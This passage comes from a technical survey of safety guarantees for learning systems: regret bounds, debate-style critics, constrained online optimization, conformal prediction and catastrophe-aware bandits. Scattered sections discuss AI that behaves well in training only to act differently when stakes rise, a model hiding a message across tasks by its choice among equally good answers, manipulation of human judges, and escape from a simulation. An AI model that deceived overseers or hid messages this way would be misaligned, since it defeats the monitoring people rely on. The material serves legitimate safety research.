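The number of bad decisions per counted error also depends on how often someone reviews the learner's decisions. In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano considers a learner that gets feedback on a random 1% of its decisions. On average, it makes 99 unreviewed bad decisions before a reviewed one leads to a correction. Each mistake the theorem counts therefore stands for about 100 bad decisions, and a bound of ten mistakes allows about 1,000. In the low-stakes formula, sparse review has much the same effect as a longer delay k.

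Sometimes the ratio is far worse. Suppose a learner has to say whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer, the overseer asks the same question about each half of the range and tests whether the three answers are consistent. The overseer then picks one half at random, splits it again, and continues until a single number remains, which a person can check by hand. If the learner counts 1 as prime but makes no other mistake, its answer for the whole range is wrong, yet every consistency test passes. The overseer catches the error only if the random path ends at 1, which has a probability of 1 in 8,000, so the learner gives 8,000 wrong answers on average before the error is caught.

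Christiano concludes that checks should go where they are most likely to find a problem, and that the system as a whole should withstand a few errors at the worst possible moments. Nobody knows how to prove anything about *when* a learner will err. The timing might even be adversarial, since a model could perform well in training only because doing so gets it selected, then act differently once the stakes are high enough.

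*Handling errors with arguments*, the follow-up essay, turns this into a design in which one AI system proposes each action for a robot and a second system, the critic, may object. If it does, the two argue in front of a person, who decides. The winner gains a point and the loser loses one, while a critic that doesn't object gets zero. Let R be the critic's maximum regret. With one chance to object per action, the critic can let about R bad actions pass, so the design gives it about R chances for every action. Missing all of them on a single bad action would bring its regret to about R, so it has to catch essentially every bad action. The person still has to settle only some multiple of R disputes. The design assumes that good plans can win an argument and bad plans lose one, and that neither system can manipulate the person judging.

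The critic can be thought of as a mixture of many models, of which 5% are sensible. Christiano associates this fraction with R = 20. Repetition helps because 20 draws from the mixture include at least one sensible model with probability 64%, compared with 5% for a single draw. Reaching 99.9% takes 135 draws.

The scheme fails, however, if R grows like √T. With N actions and R chances for each, the critic plays T = RN rounds. Then R = √(RN), so R = N, and the person has to judge every action. Christiano hopes to avoid this by leaving a margin between the plans that the proposer should find and the plans that the critic must stop, and he admits that this could become a key challenge. Under realizability, R can grow more slowly, because the number of mistakes needn't grow with T.

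### Harm that builds up in small steps

Christiano himself points out that low stakes per decision don't imply low risk overall. Even if safeguards forced every big change to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, the situation could still deteriorate gradually if people didn't understand what each piece did.

This harm enters the formula through ε′. A perfect objective would penalise every small step for its share of the eventual damage, so training would discourage such steps. An objective based on human approval doesn't penalise damage that people don't notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI alignment research is full of tasks where human approval does not indicate that the work is correct, and expects automated research to contain more undetected, systematic errors than research by people. Existing systems show signs of the problem too. Redwood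 Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes their misbehaviour mainly to poor training incentives, which come from the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check. It finds no sign of intentional sabotage, but this makes little difference to the bound, since an error that the objective rewards persists whether or not it is intended.

A deliberately harmful model could also serve a hidden aim without ever giving a bad answer, by choosing among the equally good answers that many tasks have. If each task has 16 good answers, each choice carries four bits of information, so over a thousand tasks the model could hide a 500-byte message. *Unexploitable search*, a 2025 proposal from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a game to prevent this. An opponent secretly picks a test that flags some answers as suspect, and the model then answers. The opponent wins if the test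 flags the answer and the opponent can find a similarly good one that passes. With unlimited computing power, the model's best strategy is to choose evenly among all good answers. If every harmful answer also has a harmless counterpart of about the same quality, at least half of the model's answers are then harmless.

In the discussion that followed, a critic saw no way to get from one half to almost all, and feared the game might even push a harmless model towards harmful answers. The critic preferred to penalize a model for departing from what a capable person would write. A defender of the game answered that this needs continuing human work and keeps the model near human ability. The defender also argued that random choice is enough when stakes are low, because a model that has to spread its answers can't easily pursue the same hidden aim across tasks. The defender doubted that the necessary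 assumptions would hold when stakes are so high that a single harmful answer is too many.

A different objection to the low-stakes bound applies even if ε′ is zero. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that incremental progress in AI could permanently deprive people of influence without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to take power. For instance, states that live on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to look after their citizens. According to the paper, aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this. The low-stakes bound compares a system with an aligned one in the same position, so aligned systems would each have zero regret even if a world full of them drifted into this outcome.

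Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described. He argues that they contain feedback that reinforces the harm but none that slows it, and that they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is a fair criticism of the forecasts, but it strengthens the guarantee only a little. Jedlička stresses that people respond to their interpretation of events rather than the events themselves, as when a rumour causes a run on a sound bank. So opposition may well arise before anybody understands the harm, but it won't necessarily target the right thing. He also expects opposition to cause serious social conflict.

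### Decisions that cannot be undone

If a single decision can destroy a tenth of the total value, ρ is 0.1. With a million decisions and no delay beyond a single round, the bound is then 100 times the total value that could be lost.

Such decisions can be hard to recognize. Suppose a disaster requires 100 conditions, each harmless by itself, and each step adds one. By Christiano's measure, the first 99 steps do almost no damage, because an aligned system could take over after any of them and never take the last. The hundredth step causes the whole loss, so a process that looks gradual can completely violate the low-stakes assumption unless something undoes the earlier steps.

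Buhl and colleagues' safety case covers an AI agent that does research in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, replacing one or two weeks of human work. After each run, the agent hands over a paper and the developers reset the datacentre. The developers have to estimate how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research, and show that the agent is very unlikely to take that many in one run. Because they can't tell where their objective fails, they assume that every error does as much harm as it could.

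Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, on average 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions. The expected number of bad actions per run is ten. If errors occur independently, the chance of 30 or more is about one in four million. But an agent that takes no bad actions in 99 runs and 1,000 in the hundredth has the same average. Retraining during the run should stop such a burst early, provided that the objective detects it.

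Buhl and colleagues state that the argument does not extend to high stakes. If a few errors are enough to cause disaster, a low error rate does not imply safety, and developers can't rely on retraining after the fact to keep the rate low. One of their ideas is to apply the same training pressure to candidate actions before the system carries any of them out, which they expect to help with the error rate but not to solve the whole problem. Christiano's design with a critic suggests a less demanding approach, in which the critic checks every action for irreversible damage but examines its overall quality only occasionally.

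Buhl and colleagues also concede that the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They think it is mainly useful earlier, when contained systems could do the alignment research that later systems require. But the harm a research paper can do depends on how people use it. If developers rely on a false result when they release a more powerful system, that one paper can do far more harm than any ρ estimated for a sealed datacentre.

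## Safety as a limit on the long-run average of harm

The low-stakes bound adds performance and harm into one total, so good work can make up for some damage. Another approach has the learner maximize its reward while keeping the long-run average of a separate penalty below a limit. *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) applies this to a controller that saves power by putting a computer's processor to sleep. The reward is the time spent asleep, and the penalty is 1 whenever the user has to wait for the processor to wake up. An occasional delay does no lasting harm, so it makes sense to limit only how often delays happen on average.

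### Why no learner can match hindsight

Separate accounts create a difficulty that ordinary regret doesn't have. Mannor and colleagues demonstrate it with a game of two actions and two situations, which is easier to follow as a story about a delivery robot. The robot drives fast or slowly, and has to choose before it knows whether the road is clear or icy. Penalties are relative to the limit, so their average may not exceed zero:

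| | Clear road | Icy road |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | reward 1, penalty −1 | reward 1, penalty +1 |
| Slow | reward 0, penalty −1 | reward −1, penalty −1 |

If at most half of the rounds are icy, a robot that always drives fast earns 1 per round and meets the limit on average. A no-regret learner would have to earn as much.

Suppose the first 1,000 rounds are icy. If the learner drives fast in all of them and the ice never melts, its average penalty stays at 1. To stay safe on a permanently icy road, it has to drive slowly at least half the time, so its rewards add up to zero at best. If the next 1,000 rounds are clear, it can then earn at most 1,000 in them, which averages 0.5 per round over all 2,000. Driving fast in every round would have earned 1 per round, with an average penalty of zero.

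A learner could also drive fast at first and become cautious later, so the opponent in the proof waits for it to slow down. The opponent keeps the road icy until the learner's share of fast rounds has fallen to 3/4, then clears the road for as many rounds as the ice lasted, and starts again. The learner must eventually let its share fall that far, or it breaks the limit. At the end of each clear phase, half of all rounds so far have been icy, so the standard in hindsight is 1. The learner has driven fast in at most 7/8 of the rounds, so it has earned at most 7/8 per round. Because this happens infinitely often, its average regret can't go to zero.

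*Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) restates the result that no learner can guarantee both sublinear regret and sublinear total violation when its regret is measured against the best fixed action that meets the limit over the whole run.

The problem arises only if the penalty depends on both the learner's speed and the opponent's choice of road. Otherwise, the learner could match the hindsight standard. For the general case, Mannor and colleagues give a strategy that reaches a lower standard, which in this game is 1 minus the share of icy rounds, or 0.5 in the example. With a single limit, no learner can guarantee more. The strategy makes calibrated forecasts of the road, meaning that ice appears in 30% of the rounds for which it forecast a 30% chance of ice. It then picks the mix of speeds that would earn the most reward within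 the limit if the forecast were right. Mannor and colleagues knew of no computationally efficient way to make such forecasts.

### A more lenient comparison

Later work mostly avoids the impossibility by comparing the learner only with fixed actions that meet the limit in *every* round. This approach assumes that at least one such action exists. Sinha and Vaze (2024), in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, liken this assumption to realizability.

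In the robot's game, this rules out always driving fast. The best remaining policy tosses a fair coin in each round, which gives an expected penalty of 0 on ice and −1 on a clear road. This policy earns an average of 0.25 per round over the 2,000 rounds. The cautious learner still earns 0.5, so its regret is now negative.

*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) proposes a compromise in which the comparison action must meet the limit over every stretch of K rounds. Always driving fast would qualify only with K = 2,000, since any shorter stretch starting at the first round has more ice than clear road. A larger K makes the comparison more demanding. For a version of the problem without rewards, Sinha and Vaze prove that the net excess over the limit grows at most like √(KT). Ignoring constants, this bound for T = 1,000,000 rounds is 10,000 when K = 100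 and 100,000 when K = 10,000.

### Whether safe rounds make up for violations

Most recent results use a common setting. The learner picks an action x from a convex set, for instance a dose between 0 and some maximum. Only then does the adversary reveal a loss and a constraint function g, where g(x) ≤ 0 means that the action was within the limit. There are two ways to add up the violations over a run:

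- net violation = sum of g(x) over all rounds
- total violation = sum of max(0, g(x)) over all rounds

If an infusion pump exceeds the limit by 999 units in one round and stays one unit below it in 999 others, its net violation is zero and its total violation is 999. The net figure suits a budget, such as a month's electricity, where saving on one day offsets overuse on another, but it makes no sense for overdoses. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) explains that if only violations count, a learner can't make up for large early ones by being very cautious later.

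Total violation is still the same for one overdose of 999 units as for 999 overdoses of one unit. *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints* (Yuan and Lamperski, 2018) squares each violation before adding them up, so that large violations are penalized more heavily. The single large overdose then counts as 998,001 and the small ones together as 999. According to *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026), algorithms for adversarial constraints often use the unsquared total.

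### Raising the price of violations

Minimizing the loss plus a fixed penalty for each unit of violation does not reliably control both regret and violation. *Trading Regret for Efficiency* (Mahdavi, Jin and Yang, 2011) proves that for any fixed penalty there are losses and a constraint for which gradient descent has either regret or violation that grows in proportion to T. For example, if a unit of violation adds a penalty of 1 but lowers the original loss by 2, the learner minimizes the combined loss by breaking the limit in every round.

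Mahdavi and colleagues wanted to save computing time, since finding the nearest action that meets a complicated constraint can be slow. Their algorithm adjusts the penalty for violating the constraint according to the violations so far. It achieves regret of order √T and violation of order T^(3/4), but it assumes that the constraint is fixed and known in advance, and it lets safe rounds cancel violations.

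Sinha and Vaze allow an adversary to choose a new constraint in every round, and count total violation. They first scale the losses and constraints so that neither can cost more than 1/2 in a round relative to an action that meets every constraint. Each round then has four steps:

1. Take an action, and observe the loss f and the constraint g.
2. Add any violation to a running total Q.
3. Form the combined loss f(x) + p · max(0, g(x)), where the price p is exp(Q/(2√T)) / (2√T).
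4. Take a gradient step on the combined loss, and move to the nearest permitted action.

The comparison action never violates a constraint, so it never pays the price. This is where the proof needs the lenient comparison. The usual regret bound for gradient descent, applied to the combined losses, gives

exp(Q/(2√T)) − 1 + regret ≤ ½ exp(Q/(2√T)) + √T

The exponential on the left is twice as large as the one on the right, so regret is at most √T + 1. In the scaled units, regret is also at least −T/2. The exponential is therefore at most of order T, so Q is at most of order √T log T.

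In the original units, let G be the steepest slope of any loss or constraint, and D the largest distance between two permitted actions. Regret is at most 2GD(√T + 1), and total violation is at most 4GD√T · ln(2(1 + 2T)). With G = D = 1 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, these bounds are 2,002 and about 60,800. No single violation can exceed 1 in this case, so the violation bound would still hold if the worst possible violation occurred in about 6% of rounds.

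Sinha and Vaze tested the algorithm on 284,807 credit card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. A small neural network estimated the probability of fraud for each transaction from 30 features, then received the correct label. The loss covered errors on legitimate transactions, while the constraint required a probability close to 1 for every fraudulent one. A fraudulent transaction given a probability of 1% added 4.6 to the total violation.

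Sinha and Vaze plotted the trade-off between frauds caught and false alarms by changing how fast the penalty on violations rises. The area under the resulting curve was about 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Total violation grew more slowly than the number of transactions, as the theory predicts, but the theorem doesn't apply to neural networks because their losses aren't convex. The paper also assumes that some setting of the network satisfies every constraint, on the grounds that very large networks can fit their data perfectly. That assumption is doubtful here because this network had only ten hidden units and about 300 weights.

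### The best bounds so far

Vaze and Sinha (2025) proposed another algorithm, which takes a gradient step on the latest loss and then moves to the nearest action that satisfies every constraint revealed so far. It does this without a weight on constraint violations. It can still violate the newest constraint because it sees that constraint only after acting.

If the action is a single number, such as a dose, each violation shortens the range of remaining actions by at least the size of the violation. A range of length 10 can shrink by at most 10 in total, so the total violation stays below a constant, however long the run lasts.

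In two dimensions the argument is harder, because a cut can remove a long thin strip or a small sharp corner. *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) shows that every violation noticeably reduces either the area or the perimeter of the remaining set. Both are finite at the start, so total violation is at most 4GD · T^(1/3), or 400 in a million rounds with G = D = 1. The paper conjectures that total violation is bounded by a constant in two dimensions too. Four months later, *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (same authors, 2026) ruled this out for the same algorithm, with an example in which violation grows at least like T^(1/4). In d dimensions the exponent in this lower bound is (d − 1)/(2d), which approaches 1/2 as d grows.

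In higher dimensions, *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets* (Sarkar and Chakrabartty, 2026) achieves √T rates for both regret and violation, without a logarithmic factor. After each round, the learner moves its action to satisfy every constraint revealed so far, then plays that action in the next round. The violation in a round is therefore at most G times the distance the action moves once that round's constraint is revealed, so the algorithm keeps these movements small. Earlier work reached the same rates in T, but with constants that could grow much faster with the dimension.

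It is also possible to accept more regret in return for less violation, as the same Sinha and Vaze show in *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025). The table gives the orders of growth, with constants, dimension and (in the third row) logarithmic factors left out:

| Result | Regret | Violation | Violation at T = 1,000,000 | Conditions |
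|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahdavi and colleagues | √T | T^(3/4) | 31,600 | Fixed, known constraint; safe rounds cancel violations |
| Sinha and Vaze (2024) | √T | √T log T | 13,800 | |
| Sinha and Vaze (2025) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/4) | 32 | One point on an adjustable trade-off |
| Balasundaram and colleagues | √T | T^(1/3) | 100 | Two dimensions |
| Sarkar and Chakrabartty | √T | √T | 1,000 | |
| Sarkar and Chakrabartty | log T | log T | 14 | Losses with a minimum curvature |

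Every entry in the violation column grows with T, but protecting against catastrophe requires a total that shrinks as T grows. Some violation is unavoidable in this setting because the learner finds out about a limit only after it has acted. To guarantee safety in every round, the learner needs more information at the start, such as one action known to be safe.

### Adaptive conformal inference

The robot's game was hard partly because the learner had to earn a high reward as well as meet the limit. If a learner has no reward to match and has an option that never causes an error, it can control its average error against any sequence. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives a wrapper that does this for black-box predictors.

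The wrapper turns a prediction, such as the position of a pedestrian two seconds from now, into a set of possible outcomes. It makes an error if the true outcome falls outside the set. Ordinary conformal prediction chooses the size of the set based on how far off past predictions were. To get 90% coverage, for example, it uses a radius that would have covered about 90% of past outcomes. This works if the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, but it can fail when conditions change.

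The adaptive version corrects itself after every round. Let α be the target error rate and αₜ the rate that the wrapper aims for in round t. The variable errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true outcome and 0 otherwise. The update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, an error lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and makes the next sets wider, while a success raises it by 0.0005 and makes them narrower. If αₜ falls to zero or below, the set contains every possible outcome, so the wrapper can't make an error and αₜ rises again. If it reaches 1, the set is empty, an error is certain, and αₜ falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

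Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ(αT − number of errors)

which rearranges to

(number of errors)/T − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(γT)

Since α_{T+1} can't leave its range, the realized error rate differs from the target by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT). If α₁ equals the target and there are 10,000 rounds, this bound is 0.905/50, or about 1.8 percentage points.

The bound is much tighter at its upper limit, which is the one that matters for safety. Errors exceed the target only to the extent that αₜ has fallen, and it can fall by at most 0.105 from its starting value of 0.1. The wrapper therefore makes between 819 and 1,021 errors in 10,000 rounds.

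This derivation doesn't depend on the data or the predictor. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on two real datasets and found it robust to visible shifts in the data. But the guarantee doesn't ensure that the sets are useful. A wrapper could ignore its predictor, output an empty set in every tenth round and the set of all possible outcomes in the others, and have an error rate of exactly 10%.

### Conformal decision theory

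Not every prediction error matters to a robot. It can misjudge a pedestrian far behind it without any consequences. *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023), by Lekeufack and colleagues, therefore applies the same kind of correction directly to decisions. A single number λₜ sets how bold the robot may be, for example how close it may pass to where it expects people to walk. After each round, the robot observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the number:

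λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − lossₜ)

Here ε is the acceptable average loss and η the step size. In place of a set that contains everything, the theory needs decisions that become safe when the robot is cautious enough. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) restates this condition precisely. There must be a level λ_safe and a number of rounds K such that, whenever λₜ stays at or below λ_safe for K rounds, the average loss over those rounds is at most ε. If λ₁ also starts no more than η below λ_safe, then after any T ≥ K rounds

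average loss ≤ ε + (λ₁ − λ_safe + Kη)/(ηT)

High losses lower λₜ, but they can't lower it far below λ_safe, because by then the robot's caution has reduced the losses. With ε = 0.1, η = 0.005, K = 20, T = 10,000 and λₜ starting 0.5 above λ_safe, the average loss is at most 11.2%.

Lekeufack and colleagues demonstrate the method in simulations of robot navigation, stock trading and manufacturing. The guarantee holds however the predictor's errors arise, but it requires the condition on cautious decisions, which can fail in an environment with traps. One bold decision there can leave the robot where caution no longer reduces the loss.

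### Errors in the most dangerous rounds

Like net violation, both conformal bounds let safe rounds offset errors. In adaptive conformal inference, a run of correct rounds also makes later errors more likely, because it narrows the prediction sets. With the numbers above, 700 correct rounds raise αₜ from 0.10 to 0.45. The sets are then so narrow that the wrapper can be wrong in each of the next 100 rounds before αₜ reaches zero. Its error rate over the 800 rounds is 12.5%, which is within the bound. If a pedestrian crossed the robot's path only in those 100 rounds, the wrapper was wrong every time a pedestrian crossed.

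This can happen without an adversary. A predictor may do well through months of good weather and then fail in the first snowstorm, when the road is most dangerous. Giving dangerous errors more weight in the loss helps somewhat, but the loss is still bounded. If a crash counts as 1 and everything else as 0, a 10% limit on the average loss still allows about 1,000 crashes in 10,000 rounds.

Even if only 1% of errors are fatal, a robot that makes 1,000 of them will almost certainly not survive. With a much lower target of 0.01%, the same step size and a start at the target, the wrapper makes at most two errors in 10,000 rounds, so the robot survives with probability at least 98%. But a single early error lowers αₜ to about −0.0049, and each success then raises it by only 0.0000005, so the wrapper outputs a set containing every possible outcome for about 9,800 rounds. A robot that has to allow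 for pedestrians anywhere would stand still for almost the entire run, which may itself be unsafe.

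## Choosing among black-box policies when some are catastrophic

A learner can safely find out that a policy is deadly if it can try the policy where nothing is at stake, for instance in a simulator. In 2016, two posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, developed an idea like this from the researcher Jessica Taylor. The learner has K policies and can't look inside any of them. Each is an arm in a bandit problem, and the learner can only try it and observe a reward R and a catastrophic risk C, both between 0 and 1. At least one policy never risks a catastrophe, but the learner doesn't know which.

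The learner tries to maximize the payoff

R − C/τ

where τ is the risk tolerance. A policy that earns the full reward of 1 breaks even at a risk of τ. The posts have very small values in mind, around 10⁻²⁰.

### Exploring before deployment

In *Online Learning 2*, the learner first explores by trying policies on various inputs, with any catastrophes happening only in simulation or in the judgement of human overseers. It then chooses one policy to deploy on inputs from a known distribution p. With probability at least 1 − δ, this policy's average payoff should be within ε of the best.

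A standard bandit algorithm can do this, but payoffs range from −1/τ to 1, and the number of trials it needs is of order

K (1 + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ) / ε²

With K = 10, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and τ = 10⁻⁸, that is about 3 × 10¹⁹ trials, ignoring constants. Dangerous inputs are rare, so random trials can miss them. A policy that fails on one input in a million has a 37% chance of passing a million random trials.

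Taylor's idea is to search for catastrophes among the inputs likely to cause them. Each policy i has a risk distribution qᵢ, the distribution of inputs given that the policy has caused a catastrophe. The learner doesn't know qᵢ but has a guess q̂ᵢ with a "grain of truth", meaning that for some known constant a, every input's probability under q̂ᵢ is at least 1/a of its probability under qᵢ. Suppose a = 10 and the policy above fails on a single input. That input has a probability of at least 10% under q̂ᵢ, so 29 samples from q̂ᵢ will include it with at least 95% probability.

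Since the learner now sees dangerous inputs far too often, it has to correct for this. It measures rewards on ordinary inputs from p, and for each input x drawn from q̂ᵢ it records the penalty

p(x) C(x, i) / (q̂ᵢ(x) τ)

On average this equals the policy's expected penalty in deployment. The technique is known as importance sampling. The learner also caps each recorded penalty at a(1 + ε), which shrinks the range of payoffs and brings the number of trials down to order

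K (1 + a(1 + ε))² ln(1/δ) / ε²

In the example this is about 431,000, and it would be the same with τ = 10⁻²⁰.

The cap can raise a deadly policy's score, but not above the safe policy's. Let c be a policy's expected penalty. Because of the grain of truth, no recorded penalty exceeds a·c. If c is below 1 + ε, the cap never applies and the policy's score is correct. If c is higher, the capped penalties still average at least 1 + ε, so the policy scores at most −ε, while the safe policy scores at least 0. The policy that fails once in a million inputs has an expected penalty of 100. If the guess gives the fatal input a probability of exactly 10%, each hit counts as 11 instead of 1,000, and the policy scores at best −0.1 instead of −99, which is still low enough to rule it out.

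The chosen policy's risk is below τ(1 + ε) per round, and the learner can lower τ without running more trials. When a reader asked in the post's discussion why the number of trials grows with a² rather than a, the reply was that the square is almost certainly unnecessary and that the main point was to replace 1/τ with a.

### Exploring during deployment

The follow-up post drops the known distribution and the separate phases. An adversary now sets the rewards and risks in every round, and the learner has to decide when to explore. Each of the T rounds goes like this:

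1. The learner sets the probability of selecting each policy and, for each policy, a probability bₜ of exploring if it is the one selected.
2. The adversary, who knows the selection probabilities, sets every policy's reward and risk.
3. The learner draws a policy and tosses a coin that lands heads with probability bₜ.
4. On heads, the round is an exploration step. The learner observes the policy's reward and risk, and nothing else happens. On tails, it is a deployment step, in which the learner gets the payoff R − C/τ but observes nothing.

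Regret is the payoff of the best single policy over all T rounds minus the learner's payoff from its deployment steps. The learner therefore gives up whatever it could have earned in a round when it uses that round to explore.

Applying Exp3 directly to R − C/τ would put a factor of 1/τ in the regret. The learner instead uses a capped payoff

S = R − min(C/τ, z)

where z is at least 1. This does no harm as long as the learner never deploys a policy in a round where the penalty exceeds z. To guarantee that, it should explore with probability at least

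eₜ = min(C/(zτ), 1)

which rises in proportion to the risk and reaches 1 at the cap. The learner doesn't know C in advance, but the model gives it an estimate êₜ of this ideal probability. It sets bₜ to êₜ or to a small base rate γ, whichever is larger.

Because the learner sees S only when it explores, it passes S/bₜ to Exp3 after an exploration step and 0 after a deployment step. Dividing by bₜ keeps the values correct on average, and Exp3 then makes its usual correction for the policies it didn't select.

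The theorem needs three assumptions:

- Some policy has zero risk in every round.
- The estimates are never too low (êₜ ≥ eₜ), and over the run they add up to at most H times the sum of the ideal probabilities.
- Exploration steps have no consequences and reveal the true risk.

Under these assumptions, the follow-up shows that with probability 1 − δ, both the regret and the number of exploration steps are of order T^(5/6), regardless of τ.

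### Why the exponent is 5/6

The exponent comes from balancing the noise in the estimates against the loss from exploring. In the proof, the values passed to Exp3 can be as large as z/γ, so Exp3's regret and the estimation error both grow like (z/γ)√T. A small z and a large γ reduce both terms.

Limiting exploration requires the opposite. The base rate alone causes about γT exploration steps. Risky policies cause more, but the learner's regret limits how often it can select them. The safe policy's capped payoffs add up to at least 0, so if the learner's regret in capped payoffs is Q, the learner's capped penalties add up to at most T + Q. Each capped penalty equals z·eₜ, so the ideal probabilities eₜ add up to at most (T + Q)/z, and their estimates add up to at most H(T + Q)/z.

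With γ = 1/z, the noise term is of order z²√T and the exploration term is of order T/z. The two are equal at z = T^(1/6), where both are of order T^(5/6). The tolerance τ drops out because it enters only through C/τ, which is capped at z before it is passed to Exp3.

The follow-up's count of exploration steps has a gap in Lemma 6, which bounds the sum of the estimates êₜ and then applies the same bound to the sum of the actual probabilities bₜ. But bₜ never falls below γ, so its sum can be larger by up to γT. With γ = T^(−1/6), this adds up to another T^(5/6), which changes the constant in the result but not the order.

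The bound is also looser than necessary. The penalty z·eₜ is divided by the exploration probability bₜ, which is at least eₜ, so the ratio never exceeds z. The values passed to Exp3 therefore lie between −z and 1/γ, whereas the proof uses a lower bound of −z/γ. Repeating the calculation with the narrower range and z = 1/γ = T^(1/4) lowers the exponent from 5/6 to 3/4.

The table gives the regret bound as a percentage of T for ten policies, H = 1 and 95% confidence:

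| Rounds (T) | As published | With base-rate exploration | With base-rate exploration and the narrower range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 225% | 235% | 107% |
| 10¹² | 19.6% | 20.6% | 3.3% |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.9% | 2.0% | 0.1% |

A learner that explores in every round earns nothing, causes no catastrophes and has a regret of at most T, the number of rounds. A regret bound above T is therefore vacuous, and the published bound is above T until T reaches roughly 80 million. After a trillion rounds, which take 32 years at one round per millisecond, the learner may still have lost a fifth of the best policy's maximum reward. It may also have needed about 22 billion exploration steps, far too many for people to judge one by one.

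The 95% figure also has a problem, because its proof treats Exp3's regret bound as if it held in every run, and δ covers only the estimation errors and the coin tosses. Exp3's guarantee, as Putta and Agrawal state it, bounds only *expected* regret against an oblivious adversary, whereas the follow-up's adversary reacts to the learner. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey describes a variant of Exp3 whose guarantee holds with high probability when losses are bounded. The cap bounds them here, so replacing Exp3 with this variant should repair the proof, with larger constants.

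### The chance of a catastrophe

The regret bound also limits how dangerous deployment can be. Let D be the sum of (1 − bₜ)Cₜ over all rounds, where Cₜ is the risk of the policy selected in round t. The chance of any catastrophe during deployment is at most D. By the definition of regret,

regret = (best policy's payoff) − (reward from deployment) + D/τ

The best policy's payoff is at least 0, because the safe policy's is, and the learner's reward is at most T. So

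D ≤ τ(T + regret)

With τ = 10⁻²⁰ and a trillion rounds, D is at most about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 80 million.

This figure would mean little on its own, because the regret bound may fail in 5% of runs, but a weaker limit holds in every run. A policy with risk eₜzτ is deployed with probability at most 1 − eₜ. Since eₜ(1 − eₜ) is never more than 1/4, each round adds at most zτ/4 to D. With z = 100, as in the published bound, the total over a trillion rounds is at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in four million.

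This second limit doesn't depend on learning, because a learner that picked policies at random would also satisfy it if it explored as often as its estimates required. Most of the safety therefore comes from the estimates and the tiny τ. Exp3 contributes reward and a limit on how much time the learner spends exploring.

Since τ doesn't affect the regret bound, it can shrink as the horizon T grows. With τ = 1/T², D is of order 1/T and goes to zero, which is necessary for protection against catastrophe. However, a smaller τ makes the other assumptions harder to satisfy.

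### What the learner has to know already

With τ = 10⁻²⁰ and z = 100, any risk of 10⁻¹⁸ or more forces the learner to explore. If even the best policy carried a background risk of 10⁻¹⁵ per round, the learner would explore in every round and never do anything. The assumption that some policy has *exactly* zero risk therefore matters. The follow-up acknowledges that while many AI systems can avoid catastrophes by staying inert, self-driving cars and spy drones can't.

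An exploration step must also reveal the probability of a catastrophe, not just whether one happened, because a risk of 10⁻¹⁸ would look like zero in any feasible number of trials. Estimates of such small risks would have to come from a model, so the guarantee would depend on the model's accuracy.

This problem goes away if the situation and the action fully determine the outcome, so that C is always 0 or 1. In that case, eₜ is 1 whenever the selected policy would cause a catastrophe, and the estimate has to be 1 as well. The estimate must therefore act as an alarm that never misses a catastrophe, and a learner with such an alarm would never deploy a catastrophic action. The assumption is even more demanding because the adversary sets the risks *after* the learner has fixed its probabilities of exploring. It therefore restricts the adversary, who may not create any danger that the estimates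 don't already cover.

Allowing for false alarms raises the regret bound. The table assumes H = 1, which allows none. With H = 10, the bound for a trillion rounds rises from 20.6% to 31%. Because H multiplies the ideal probabilities, the estimates must still be exactly zero for a learner that always selects the safe policy. This requirement looks stricter than necessary, since a small rate of false alarms would only add exploration steps, much as the base rate does.

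According to the follow-up post, good estimates of risk would be very hard to get and would generally take a lot of data, perhaps with labels from simulations or human operators. *Online Learning 2* warns that it may be very difficult to find a guess with a grain of truth for every policy and every input, and that the learner may not know the distribution of inputs in deployment. It adds that the method fails if the AI system can escape from the simulation, because exploration then has consequences.

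A bandit result from 2025 shows how much regret can depend on whether exploration has real consequences. In Liaw and Plaut's model, a learner either abstains or commits to an existing policy, and every trial has real consequences. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 − Ld, where d is the distance from a familiar input, and inputs are drawn independently from a distribution so spread out that the average d is infinite. A learner that always commits in the first round then has infinite expected regret from that round alone. If it could run the same trial in a simulator, it would lose at most one round's reward.

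### Later work on rare, extreme losses

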